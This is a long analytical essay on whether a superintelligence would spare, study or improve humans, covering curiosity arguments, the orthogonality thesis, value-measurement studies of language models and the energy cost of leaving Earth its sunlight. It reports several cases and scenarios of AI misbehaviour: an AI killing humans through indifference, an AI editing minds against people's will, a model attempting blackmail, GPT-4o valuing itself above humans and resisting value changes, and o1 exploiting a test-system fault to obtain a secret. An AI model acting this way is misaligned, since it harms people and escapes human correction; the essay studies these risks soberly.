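A superintelligence might need a whole civilisation if it could only find out what people would do by letting them do it. Morris (2025), a science journalist, makes a similar argument in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, a speculative paper about how humans and advanced AI could coexist. When many agents adapt to one another, she argues, each choice changes the conditions for all the others, so "no snapshot, no matter how detailed, can fully forecast the outcome". The term for this, "sideways causation", comes from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Morris thinks planets where it happens are very rare and exceptionally good sources of information.

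She is probably right that nobody could forecast history in detail. A superintelligence with a perfect map of every brain on Earth might still not be able to predict who would win an election in 60 years, just as it might not be able to predict the weather on a particular day next spring.

On Schmidhuber's theory, a curious agent wants surprises that it can later explain. Being unpredictable isn't enough to hold its interest, since static is unpredictable too. Human history would have to keep producing new patterns, such as new kinds of government or music, and not just new names and dates.

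Even then, the agent might prefer other histories to ours. Someone who wants to know what caused the French Revolution would learn more from rerunning the 1780s a hundred times with different harvests than from watching the 2080s once. Morris thinks such reruns are impossible, because nobody could reproduce the conditions that shaped human thought over geological time, or run them in parallel. If so, a superintelligence that wanted to understand human history would have only ours to study.

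The argument from curiosity that best supports keeping human civilisation free is that a superintelligence can learn what people do when left alone only by leaving them alone. Zoologists watch wild birds from a hide for the same reason. The population would also have to be large, because a captive village of 500 people won't develop institutions such as a stock exchange.

However, leaving people alone would mean letting their wars and epidemics continue. The superintelligence would have to hide, or else study people who knew it was there. It would have a reason to keep watching only as long as it learned more from our history than it could by using the Earth for something else.

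### Humans as a rare sample

Musk also said at the xAI launch that we have seen no evidence of consciousness anywhere else, which suggested to him that it is extremely rare. Schmidhuber thinks it quite plausible that ours is the first civilisation within the few hundred million light years we can reliably observe. If they are right, humans may be the only technological species within reach that evolved naturally. A superintelligence that planned to explore the galaxy might want to know what else evolution could produce and whether it would be dangerous, and we would be its best evidence.

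An agent that sought compression progress wouldn't be interested in something just because it was rare, since what it learned from a unique thing might not explain anything else. Newton's law compressed so much data because the same few symbols described both apples and planets. Likewise, studying humans would be most useful to the agent if the findings also applied to other evolved minds, and it couldn't be sure they did until it encountered such minds.

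Curiosity would give a superintelligence a good reason not to destroy its only examples of humans, but not necessarily to preserve a whole civilisation. It could study many questions about evolution using an archive of genomes and brain scans. If it wanted a living population, it would need enough people to avoid inbreeding. If 5,000 were enough, to pick an illustrative number, it could keep fewer than one in a million of the people alive now, and they could live on an island.

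### Knowledge that comes only from experience

Morris also makes an argument that doesn't depend on whether anyone can predict us. It begins with Mary's Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned everything books can teach about the colour blue. When she leaves and sees the sky, she seems to learn something new, namely what blue looks like. Morris concludes that experience contains a kind of knowledge that nobody can acquire from outside.

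A superintelligence might have experiences of its own, but it couldn't check whether they gave it the same insights that ours give us. If it got rid of humans, it might lose something valuable and never find out what. Morris therefore thinks a superintelligence seeking knowledge would preserve us as a precaution, unless we threatened it. She adds that it would have to respect our autonomy, because coercion could destroy the conditions in which people produce knowledge.

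The argument about experience favours biological humans over emulations, unlike the arguments about prediction and rarity. Nobody could confirm that an emulation of Mary saw blue as she did, so a cautious agent would keep the original. An archive could not replace her, because it experiences nothing.

But it is hard to see what the superintelligence would gain. If Mary can tell it what she learned, it can write down her answer and no longer needs her. If she can't, keeping her alive won't give it that knowledge. Some philosophers also think Mary gains an ability, such as recognising blue when she sees it, rather than learning a new fact.

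Morris could reply that our experiences give us ideas we wouldn't otherwise have, and that a superintelligence could benefit from those ideas without sharing the experiences. But the superintelligence could judge the ideas from outside, and would probably have better ones.

Her precaution is also hard to limit to humans. Bats and octopuses may have experiences that nobody else can check, and so may the minds that a superintelligence could create with the resources we use. Preserving eight billion people would mean not creating some of those minds, whose insights might be just as valuable. Humans already exist and extinction is hard to reverse, which is a reason to keep a varied group of people, but not necessarily a large one.

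Morris assumes that every intelligent agent seeks knowledge because every goal requires some, but she says an agent needn't collect as much as possible. A superintelligence that makes paperclips has to know a lot about steel, but it doesn't need to know what blue looks like to Mary. Her argument therefore works best for an agent that values knowledge for its own sake.

In his 2026 paper, Van Belle proposes a similar "insurance" principle that highly sentient beings would guard older species because some of their qualities could otherwise be lost. He gives it a "high" confidence rating but calls his ratings subjective and says no empirical evidence supports any of his principles.

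Van Belle also asks what humans could offer that a superintelligence couldn't produce for itself. He rules out our reasoning and doubts that our art or philosophy would be good enough. That leaves our bodily experience, the way our societies work, and the culture we have accumulated. A superintelligence could keep most of that culture in an archive without keeping humans alive, but it would need at least one living society to study how societies work. Van Belle thinks that the quality, depth and intensity of experience would matter more than the quantity, so a few people with intense lives might be worth more to it than billions with ordinary ones.

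He also warns that we might not like what a superintelligence valued in us. Some humans value pigs mainly for their flavour, sharks for their fins and rhinoceroses for their horns. The demand for pork keeps hundreds of millions of pigs alive, many in crowded sheds, while the demand for horn has helped to bring some kinds of rhinoceros close to extinction. A superintelligence interested only in human dreams might keep a great many of us alive but asleep.

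## Being able to improve humans without wanting to

A superintelligence that had no work for humans and nothing left to learn from them might still want to make them healthier, cleverer or happier. It would probably be able to, but the claim that it would do so needs a separate argument. People who find the prospect comforting tend to infer that claim from the ability alone.

### What improving humans could mean

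Curing disease is the least controversial way to improve people. Almost everyone with malaria wants to be rid of it, and the cured patient is the same person as before. Extending life is more controversial, since some people would happily live for a thousand years and others dread the idea. Raising intelligence changes the mind that has to judge the result. Merging people with machines changes them the most, because someone who replaced enough of her brain with hardware would no longer be a biological human.

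In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) describes how Joe Tsien and his colleagues made mice better at learning by giving them extra copies of a gene for part of a receptor that brain cells use in learning. The mice also seem to have become more sensitive to pain. Pearce suggests that a human who copied the change could offset the added sensitivity by altering a second gene, which affects how much pain people feel, but he admits that the side effects to keep track of would soon multiply.

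A superintelligence would be better than any geneticist at finding a safe set of changes to improve humans. This is a problem in biology and engineering, so it falls under the premise that a superintelligence would surpass us at every task, given the chance to prepare. That preparation could be slow, because Pearce points out that humans live so long that proper trials of radical genetic changes would take decades.

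Calling a change an improvement also requires a standard. A woman with a perfect memory would always remember where she left her keys, but she would also remember every humiliation. Whether she is better off depends on what she cares about, and a superintelligence that gave her that memory might judge by a different standard.

### Why the ability doesn't bring the wish

The knowledge that lets a doctor cure a patient would also let her poison him, and it doesn't make her want to do either. Bostrom generalises this point in his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could, for example, want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently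 wanted to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom compares the thesis to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. Even if you believe a medicine will save a stranger's life, you will fetch it only if you want the stranger to live, or want something else that his survival would bring. On Hume's view, a superintelligence could know how to cure every disease and have no desire to do it.

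The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it shows only that a superintelligence able to improve humans wouldn't necessarily want to. It doesn't show that a superintelligence is unlikely to care about us or, as Bostrom notes, that giving one a particular goal would be easy.

Even if a superintelligence knew what people want better than they do, it might still give them something they would hate. A good con artist also knows what his victims want, and he cheats them anyway. A common slogan for this, "the genie knows but doesn't care", appears in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*.

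Some critics think the slogan describes a machine that could not exist. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, retells a thought experiment by Yudkowsky in which developers tell an AI to maximise happiness. It measures happiness by counting smiling faces, so it fills the universe with tiny smileys. The critics reply that a machine that reduced happiness to smileys would hardly be intelligent. They are right if the machine was trying to make people happy and misunderstood happiness. But if its training gave it the goal of producing smiles, it made no mistake. It could know that its developers meant happiness and still pursue smiles, just as many biologists know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children and still use contraception.

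Developers also have to shape a system's goals while it is still too limited to fully understand what the developers intend. By the time it understands, it already has whatever goals the training produced. It may recognize that those goals would horrify its developers, but it would need some reason to care.

People may one day face a similar choice about chimpanzees. If a few extra genes can help a mouse learn, something similar might work in an animal much closer to us. Yet hardly anyone wants to make chimpanzees smarter, including people who love them and would rather protect their forests. They might doubt that smarter chimpanzees would be happier, or think the money should go to hospitals, but many have simply never wanted to do it.

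When people improve animals, they often do it for their own purposes. Tsien's mice were useful for studying memory. European governments have vaccinated wild foxes against rabies, largely to protect people, pets and livestock.

One weakness of the comparison with chimpanzees is that humans have few resources to spare. Someone who wouldn't pay for a billion-dollar programme to educate chimpanzees might still press a button that did it for free, and a superintelligence might be able to improve us almost that easily. That ease would matter only if it had at least a faint wish to improve us.

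### Indifference, editing and help

Suppose a superintelligence could alter anyone's brain at will, and consider a widow who can't stop grieving. What it did would depend on which of three kinds of agent it was:

- An indifferent agent has no wish to improve humans. It would leave her alone, unless it wanted the land her house stood on.
- An editor improves humans by its own standard. If it disliked distress, it might remove her grief, together with as much of her love for her husband as it had to.
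- A helper improves people as they themselves would want. It might find that she wanted to sleep through the night but go on missing him.

People would probably change nature if they could. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page of their online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares note that even keen conservationists might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, or at least anaesthetise animals that larvae eat alive. They expect that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would also want to change us in some ways.

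A superintelligence that edited our genes might see us as a harmful species, like the mosquito, rather than as an animal whose pain should be relieved. Humans kill billions of animals, and Pearce calls the violent tendencies we inherited "legacy malware". He wants people to rewrite their own genes as they choose. A superintelligence that agreed with his diagnosis but didn't care about our choices could remove our taste for meat and our willingness to fight, and then perhaps our competitiveness.

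An editor could be worse for humans than an indifferent agent, because it has a reason to keep people alive, possibly in a condition they would have hated. An indifferent agent might kill everyone by using the Earth for something else, but it would have no reason to keep anyone in misery. In *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a distorted kind of devotion might lead an AI to keep humans alive against their will, or to stop them having children while it made the last generation comfortable.

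Editing someone's mind can also remove their objection to being edited. If a widow says she is glad that her grief was edited away, her gratitude doesn't show that the editor did the right thing, because the same edit produced it. People under an ordinary tyrant can hope that he dies or makes a mistake, but a tyrant who could rewrite what they want could remove that hope.

Some editors would be better than this, and one that only wanted to rid humans of cancer would be wonderful to have. Someone who would rather live a heavily altered life than die might also choose almost any editor over an indifferent agent that needed the Earth. But if the indifferent agent went to another star and left humans alone, most people would probably prefer it to an editor that rewrote their personalities.

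A helpful AI sounds much better, but it is hard to say exactly what it should do. If it granted every wish, it would have to destroy humanity as soon as one person asked. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that governs people by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much people come to resent those values. Another AI they imagine lets people change but gradually nudges them towards its own tastes.

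A helper therefore has to consider what people would want if they knew more or had thought for longer, not just what they ask for. But the more it relies on its own judgement of this, the more its mistakes resemble editing people. If it decides that a wiser version of the widow would stop grieving, it will perform the same operation on her. A sensible helper would usually ask her first, and would let her refuse.

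Yudkowsky and Soares think people could in principle build an AI that "does what we mean" without listing every human value, but they don't think present training methods can produce one. They consider it more important in practice that an AI let people correct it when people find they have made a mistake.

### Whether it would discover moral truths

Some people expect a superintelligence to work out how it ought to treat humans. It would be far better at philosophy than we are, so if there are moral truths, it should find them. It might then act on them, as some people gave up owning slaves once they became convinced slavery was wrong.

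Bostrom replies that if Hume was right, knowing what is good isn't enough to make anyone do it. Even if Hume was wrong and moral beliefs can motivate people by themselves, a stronger desire can outweigh them. For example, a man may sincerely believe that eating meat is wrong and still eat it. Bostrom adds that an agent might be extremely intelligent but lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts fully.

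He illustrates the gap between intelligence and full rationality with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future as anyone would, except for pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, and most people would agree. But the man could still be brilliant at planning, and might book all his dental operations for Tuesdays, months ahead.

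A superintelligence is by definition extremely good at philosophy, so it would probably grasp moral facts. It would be odd if it could settle any ethical dispute we gave it but missed something an ordinary philosopher understood.

So the dispute is mainly about whether moral knowledge would motivate a superintelligence. If fully understanding a moral truth always produces a desire strong enough to override all others, then Bostrom's thesis is false for superintelligences that understand moral truths. But that is a very strong claim, and the man with the steak is some evidence against it. A defender could reply that he doesn't *fully* understand that eating meat is wrong. Unless we can test for full understanding without checking what people do, this reply makes the claim true by definition.

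Even a superintelligence that acted on moral truths might not improve us in ways we would like. It might conclude that it should use our resources to create happier beings, or change us so that we stop harming animals. It might instead conclude that nobody may alter a person without her consent, and so help only in ways we agreed to. People who expect AI to discover morality usually assume that morality will favour humans.

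An agent also has a reason to protect its existing goals from change. An agent that wants paperclips can expect fewer of them if it later comes to want something else. Bostrom lists some exceptions, including an agent that takes on a new final goal so that others will trust it in a deal. That might help humans, but only while the superintelligence still wanted deals with them. Another exception is an agent with a final goal about its own goals, such as wanting to become compassionate, but somebody would first have to give it that goal.

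### Whether intelligence needs many values

Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, rejects any separation between intelligence and values. He argues that knowledge and values evolved together in animals. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, so the taste is both a prediction that the berry will do harm and a judgement that it is bad.

He thinks any intelligent agent needs shortcuts like this. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways to write a 500-word answer with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. No computer could check them all, and the real world offers far more possibilities than chess or writing. The difficulty of knowing which possibilities to ignore is called the frame problem.

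According to Heylighen, humans solve this problem with a large collection of partly conflicting values that direct attention to what matters. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have no such guide. If it tried to remove every obstacle to making them, it would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and would never finish. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid this by absorbing human values along with human writing. He is confident that such a model would never suggest feeding people into a paperclip factory.

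His chess example undermines his argument. Chess programs beat every human while examining a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. They rely on estimates of which positions look promising, and these all serve the single goal of winning. An agent can likewise have thousands of rules of thumb about the world, which is much less tidy than a chessboard, and still have one final goal. A company can have detailed policies on hiring, safety and advertising, and follow all of them only because they increase its profits.

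An agent with many values might still have none that concern us. A tigress feels hunger and fear, enjoys rest and protects her cubs, but none of this helps deer.

Heylighen's case is stronger for today's language models, because they do learn from human writing. But human writing includes murder plots as well as arguments against murder. He accepts that an AI trying to save its user's job might look for material to blackmail the user's boss, and says developers need guardrails against this. If a model that has absorbed human values could still try blackmail, those values don't reliably prevent harmful plans.

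He also argues that language models have no goals of their own and act only in response to prompts. If so, they want neither to harm humans nor to improve them. A superintelligence of this kind would cure diseases when someone asked it to, and whether it acted as an editor or a helper would depend on who asked.

### Whether developers can train care into an AI

Several people in AI want to shape its values deliberately. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested giving AI something like a maternal instinct. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested making it care about sentient life, meaning all beings that can feel. Anthropic gives its AI model, Claude, a written "constitution", which Heylighen describes as ethical rules for the model to take into account.

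The orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal can be combined with superintelligence, allows for a superintelligence that cares about humans. The difficulty is in giving it that goal rather than one that only looks similar during training.

One reason for hope is that today's models learn human concepts early. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that developers first train a model on a vast amount of human writing, so it has to learn what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean long before it could be superintelligent. Developers may not have to explain human values to a system too limited to understand them. But a model can know what honesty is without being honest, so developers still have to make it act on these concepts.

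Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would reliably make an AI care about people. They compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having descendants but left us caring mostly about things that used to go along with that, such as sex. Such training might likewise leave an AI wanting something that merely went along with care during training, such as people who look contented.

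They argue against the hope that AI will love us as its parents. Nearly all mammals and birds look after their young, they note, but the young look after their parents in only a few species. Hinton's idea casts the AI as the mother, so it is modelled on much more common animal behaviour. But good mothers also overrule their children. They can usually expect the children to grow up and make their own decisions, whereas a superintelligence might never think we had grown up.

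A different problem with Sutskever's idea is that humans are only a small part of sentient life. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that counts all creatures about equally and so builds a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Nobody knows whether nematodes feel anything. But if software can feel, a superintelligence could create as many sentient beings as its computers could hold, and humans might become a tiny minority of those it cared about.

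Training an AI to avoid anything that people would regret could fail as a safeguard, because the AI could prevent the regret instead of the harm. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines a wish-granting device with a Regret Button, built to avoid any future in which the user presses it. When a wish goes wrong, a burning beam falls and kills the user before he can press the button. An AI that edits humans could prevent the press more gently, by making people who never regret anything.

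Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence of the right kind of care. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. A chatbot can do little to please someone besides giving a good answer, while a superintelligence could do it by rearranging the person's brain. However, Yudkowsky and Soares have never observed a superintelligence either, and the comparison with evolution is loose. Developers can test a model and train it again, whereas nobody was checking evolution's results and adjusting the next generation when humans started using contraception.

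### How current models weigh human and AI interests

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to measure what existing language models prefer. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model tended to pick the first one.

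They then gave each outcome a score, or utility, with an average *μ* and a variance *σ*² that allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

*P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))*

where *Φ* turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. For example, if *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If no set of scores fits a model's answers, the model has no consistent preferences. The scores fitted larger models better. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* less than 1% of the time.

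To compare different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of having *N* units of each one:

*U(N) = a ln N + b*

Suppose *a* is 1 for both American and Japanese lives, but *b* is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives. Since the natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, ten American lives then have the same utility as one Japanese life. The researchers found roughly this exchange rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also found that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

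These results are disturbing, but it isn't clear that they show how GPT-4o would act. Mazeika and colleagues say that the same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. It is hard to see why any developer or user would have taught it to value Japanese lives ten times as much as American ones, so the ratio may come from quirks in its training data that only show up in thousands of forced choices. On open-ended questions, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time. The scores therefore predict some behaviour, but a model that placed a low value on somebody's life in the test might still give that person good medical advice.

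Another experiment tested whether models favour writing by AI. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used human-written advertisements for 109 products, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and the plot summaries of 250 films. Five language models wrote their own versions. The same models then chose between the human and AI versions, seeing each pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants also judged some of the pairs, without knowing who wrote what. The table shows how often each group chose the AI version.

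| | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The models chose AI writing more often than people did in five of the six comparisons. Laurito and colleagues warn that if AI assistants decide on purchases or applications, they may discriminate against people who write without AI. But only six people judged each kind of text, and they could say they had no preference, while the models were prompted to recommend one item.

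Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices from the experiment to test whether models prefer AI writing because each recognises and favours its own work. For the product descriptions, models chose their own text over the human version 78.8% of the time, and other models' text over the human version 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the advantage for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so it may be zero. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point advantage, but it could easily have missed one of two or three points.

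The models therefore seem to prefer a certain style. Żatuchin cites a finding by Wataoka and colleagues that models acting as judges give higher marks to text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. This preference would explain the results without assuming that the models are loyal to AI. A model that favors smooth product descriptions may have no view about whether humans should flourish.

None of these tests can show whether a model that gives kind answers cares about people or has only learned which answers they approve of. Selfish answers may likewise have been learned from stories about selfish robots. The tests also measure choices between short texts, by models from 2024 or earlier that could not bring about the outcomes they chose.

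Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had values more like one another's, objected more to having those values changed, and were more opposed to gaining power by force. In a superintelligence, resistance to correction would be a bad sign and reluctance to use force a good one. But Mazeika and colleagues think the similarity probably comes from training on much of the same data, and a superintelligence that learned mostly from its own experiments might not follow any of these trends.

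### Whether humans could improve themselves and keep up

Humans might not need a superintelligence to improve them if they could improve themselves. Pearce predicts that people will edit their own genes, grow new brain cells and add computer chips to their brains, with AI helping them plan each change. They could enlarge their skulls to make room. Because better AI would help people improve themselves further, he expects biological humans and AI to advance together instead of one replacing the other.

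Pearce expects changes that pass from parents to children to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years. Adults who edited themselves could change faster, but he grants that people can change software faster still. Every advance in AI that helped someone redesign a brain could also help redesign AI. If, for illustration, human ability doubled every 20 years and AI's doubled every year, then after 20 years humans would be twice as capable as they were at the start, and AI would be about a million times as capable as it was.

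Pearce answers that digital computers aren't conscious and the highest kind of intelligence requires consciousness. If he is right, no digital computer could surpass us at everything. When he wrote this in 2012, his latest example of an unconscious machine was Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer. AI has since learned to write essays and computer programs, though nobody has established whether it is conscious, so it seems doubtful that a lack of consciousness would limit what AI can do.

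Human self-improvement might matter more before a superintelligence exists. If people first became wise enough to build one that helped them, they wouldn't have to keep up with it forever. But they would have to improve themselves before anyone built a superintelligence, and Pearce's timetable doesn't make that likely.

Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) doubts that people could keep up with AI by merging with it, though a person who is partly AI would seem to get faster as AI does. The essay argues that surgeons could implant guns in people's arms but that this would be a terrible idea, and that a calculator in your head isn't much better than one in your hand. Existing implants, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, mostly restore abilities that other people already have. A real merger would mean rewiring every part of the brain.

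The essay also predicts that a merged human would soon be worse than AI alone, just as human help stopped improving the play of chess programs. Other fields may also have a period in which people still help, but it will probably be over by the time anyone can merge a brain with an AI. A few rich eccentrics might merge anyway, but they would still be behind AI, though by slightly less than everyone else.

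This applies to people who keep their biological brains, which would be the slow part of the combination. Someone could avoid this limit by replacing her neurons one at a time, like Maria in Chalmers's example, and running the new parts faster. She might then keep up with the machines, but she would no longer be a biological human.

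## How much it would have to care for humans to survive

If a superintelligence far surpassed biological humans, their survival would depend on what it did with the Earth. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that even a superintelligence that was indifferent to humans would kill them in the course of doing something else. Some researchers accept this but think many people might survive, because sparing them would take so few resources that a superintelligence would need to care about them only very slightly.

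### How indifference would kill

Living things contain a lot of energy, which is why animals eat them. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on a square metre in a day. A superintelligence could take energy from both the Sun and the Earth's forests, so the Sun's far greater energy wouldn't be a reason for it to spare the forests, though people often argue that it would. If it didn't care about anything living in a forest, it would burn the trees whenever they held more energy than it took to collect them.

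A superintelligence could also kill everyone without touching the Earth. If it built a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors that captures a star's light, around the Sun, the Earth would freeze. Soares adds that it might kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputed parts of this in the comments on the essay. He thinks pollution is more likely than a Dyson sphere to kill people, because machines that built factories as fast as they could would wreck the climate as a by-product. He also thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation would need much less than a trillionth of its resources to guard against people.

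### How much energy it would want

The danger from industry and Dyson spheres arises only if a superintelligence wants a great deal of energy and material. Bostrom expects it to, because he thinks agents with very different final goals will want some of the same means, such as resources. He calls this instrumental convergence. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* separates the claim that resources would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will probably pursue them. The first can be true without the second. For example, a million dollars would help most people do something they want, but hardly anyone robs a bank to get it.

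Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to work out how an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to behave. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards keeping the desires it has. He doubts that it would reliably seek resources, because it might as easily want a desert left empty as filled with solar panels.

One could object that an agent that wanted the desert empty forever would still want the means to guard it. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a discussion of an earlier draft, Gallow says critics could best challenge how he spreads probability over possible desires. His result weakens the claim that almost any goal would lead an agent to seek resources. It matters less for the goals companies are likely to give their AIs, since the difficult work companies want done usually takes energy and equipment.

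In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that an AI might want power without wanting it enough to wipe anyone out. A country that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy all its competitors, because it may also give some weight to the welfare of people abroad.

Yudkowsky doubts that AIs will be so moderate. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines that OpenAI builds an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would call that a failure and build another. He also thinks that training AIs on hard problems makes them persistent. His example is a security test of OpenAI's o1 model, in which the software o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. o1 found a fault in the test system, started a new copy of the software, and made that copy print the secret text.

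A commenter replied that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, may lead by 2.5 points with 20 moves left, then play carelessly and win by only half a point. It does this because its goal is to win by any margin. Go programs that aim for the largest margin don't do this.

How many resources an AI would seek depends on whether its goals can ever be complete. An AI that wanted to cure one disease might stop when the disease was gone, but one that wanted as many paperclips as possible would never stop. Yudkowsky expects that an AI with a hundred goals would probably have at least one that a little more energy could always advance, and that this one goal would be enough to make it want all of the Sun's energy.

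### The price of sunlight

A superintelligence that enclosed the Sun could leave a hole just large enough to light the Earth. To find the cost, imagine a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance, *d*. The Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc on that sphere:

*share of sunlight = πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d²*

The Earth's radius *r* is 6.4 million metres and its distance *d* from the Sun is 150 billion metres, so it receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave humans that sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion.

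The hole would have to follow the Earth around its orbit. A swarm of separate collectors might manage this by moving aside as the Earth passed. If the collectors couldn't move, the superintelligence would have to leave a permanent gap along the whole orbit, as wide as the Earth:

*share of sunlight = (2πd × 2r) / 4πd² = r / d*

That is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, or more than 90,000 times as much light.

Keeping people alive without the rest of the Earth would take far less power than preserving the whole planet. At 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies need 800 gigawatts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 475 trillion times as much.

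| What the superintelligence provides | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed gap along the Earth's orbit | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | $7 million |
| A hole that follows the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| Energy for eight billion bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |

The gap loses more sunlight than the moving hole because nearly all the light that escapes through the gap misses the Earth. The hole still lets through far more energy than human bodies use, since nearly all the sunlight that reaches the Earth warms oceans, deserts and air. The bodies use 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of that sunlight.

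A person can't live on 100 watts of sunlight, because crops waste most of the light they receive and people also need air, water and warmth. But even if supporting each person took a thousand times as much energy as her body uses, everyone together would need only about half a percent of the sunlight that comes through the hole. The most efficient way to keep humans alive is therefore to put them in sealed shelters and use the rest of the planet for something else.

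One commenter noted that a hole might not be enough, because the collectors would give off heat, and the Earth could receive about as much of it as it now receives in sunlight. The superintelligence would have to direct the heat elsewhere or shield the Earth, which would take a little more of its resources. Another commenter pointed out that a superintelligence could eventually use other stars as well, and guessed that this makes the Earth's share smaller by a further factor of about 10²⁰.

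### Why a low price isn't a reason to pay

Yudkowsky wrote about Arnault to answer people who think a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone just because the solar system is large. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a stranger, but he won't unless he wants to. If he bought $77 items at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are many more things he could buy for $77.

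Several readers thought Arnault was a poor example for Yudkowsky to choose. Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who guessed that such a rich man would spare something for the needy would have been right. Yudkowsky replied that he never denied Arnault does some good. Arnault gives to causes he cares about, and a superintelligence might not care about humans.

Humans would also be asking to keep the sunlight they already have, not asking for a gift. One commenter suggested that a better comparison is whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77. He surely wouldn't, but most people love their mothers, so the comparison assumes a feeling that a superintelligence might lack.

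Arnault also has to think about the next person who asks. Giving $77 to everyone alive would cost him $616 billion, which he doesn't have. A superintelligence might face similar requests, even though there is only one Earth. Another reader imagined a future AI, GPT-100, explaining that if it gave humans an Earth, all the GPT-99s would want one too, followed by the GPT-98s. Humans could answer that they came first, but that would help only if GPT-100 cared who came first.

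### A billionth of everything

Christiano agrees that a superintelligence needs some reason to spare humans, but he thinks a very weak one would do. He estimates that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. Most of that gain comes from speed. He guesses that keeping the Earth habitable while it built its first factories and spacecraft would delay the AI by about a month.

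A month's delay matters a little because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount of matter a superintelligence could reach shrank steadily to nothing over ten billion years. It would then lose one part in 120 billion of that matter by waiting a month.

Christiano argues that if keeping humans alive takes so little of an AI's resources, even tiny preferences will decide what happens. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they don't believe in. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and thinks it would be likely to have some preference about humans because they built it. He can see how someone might put the chance that it cares a little about humans as low as 50%, but not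 10%.

Christiano recognises that the argument works in both directions. If a superintelligence would gain almost nothing by killing everyone, even a slight like or dislike of humans would be enough to decide whether they survive.

Soares replied that his essay was only about an AI that cares nothing for humans, and that whether an AI would care is a separate question. He thinks making an AI that cares even a tiny bit once it is very capable and has reflected on its goals is almost as hard as making one that cares properly. His essay doesn't defend this view at length, so it leaves Christiano's main argument unanswered.

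### When slight caring would not be enough

For humans to survive, a superintelligence would have to value their survival more than the resources needed to keep them alive. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI that would pay one dollar for your survival. This would help you while air and food were free, but it wouldn't pay for an artificial habitat after machines had dismantled the Earth.

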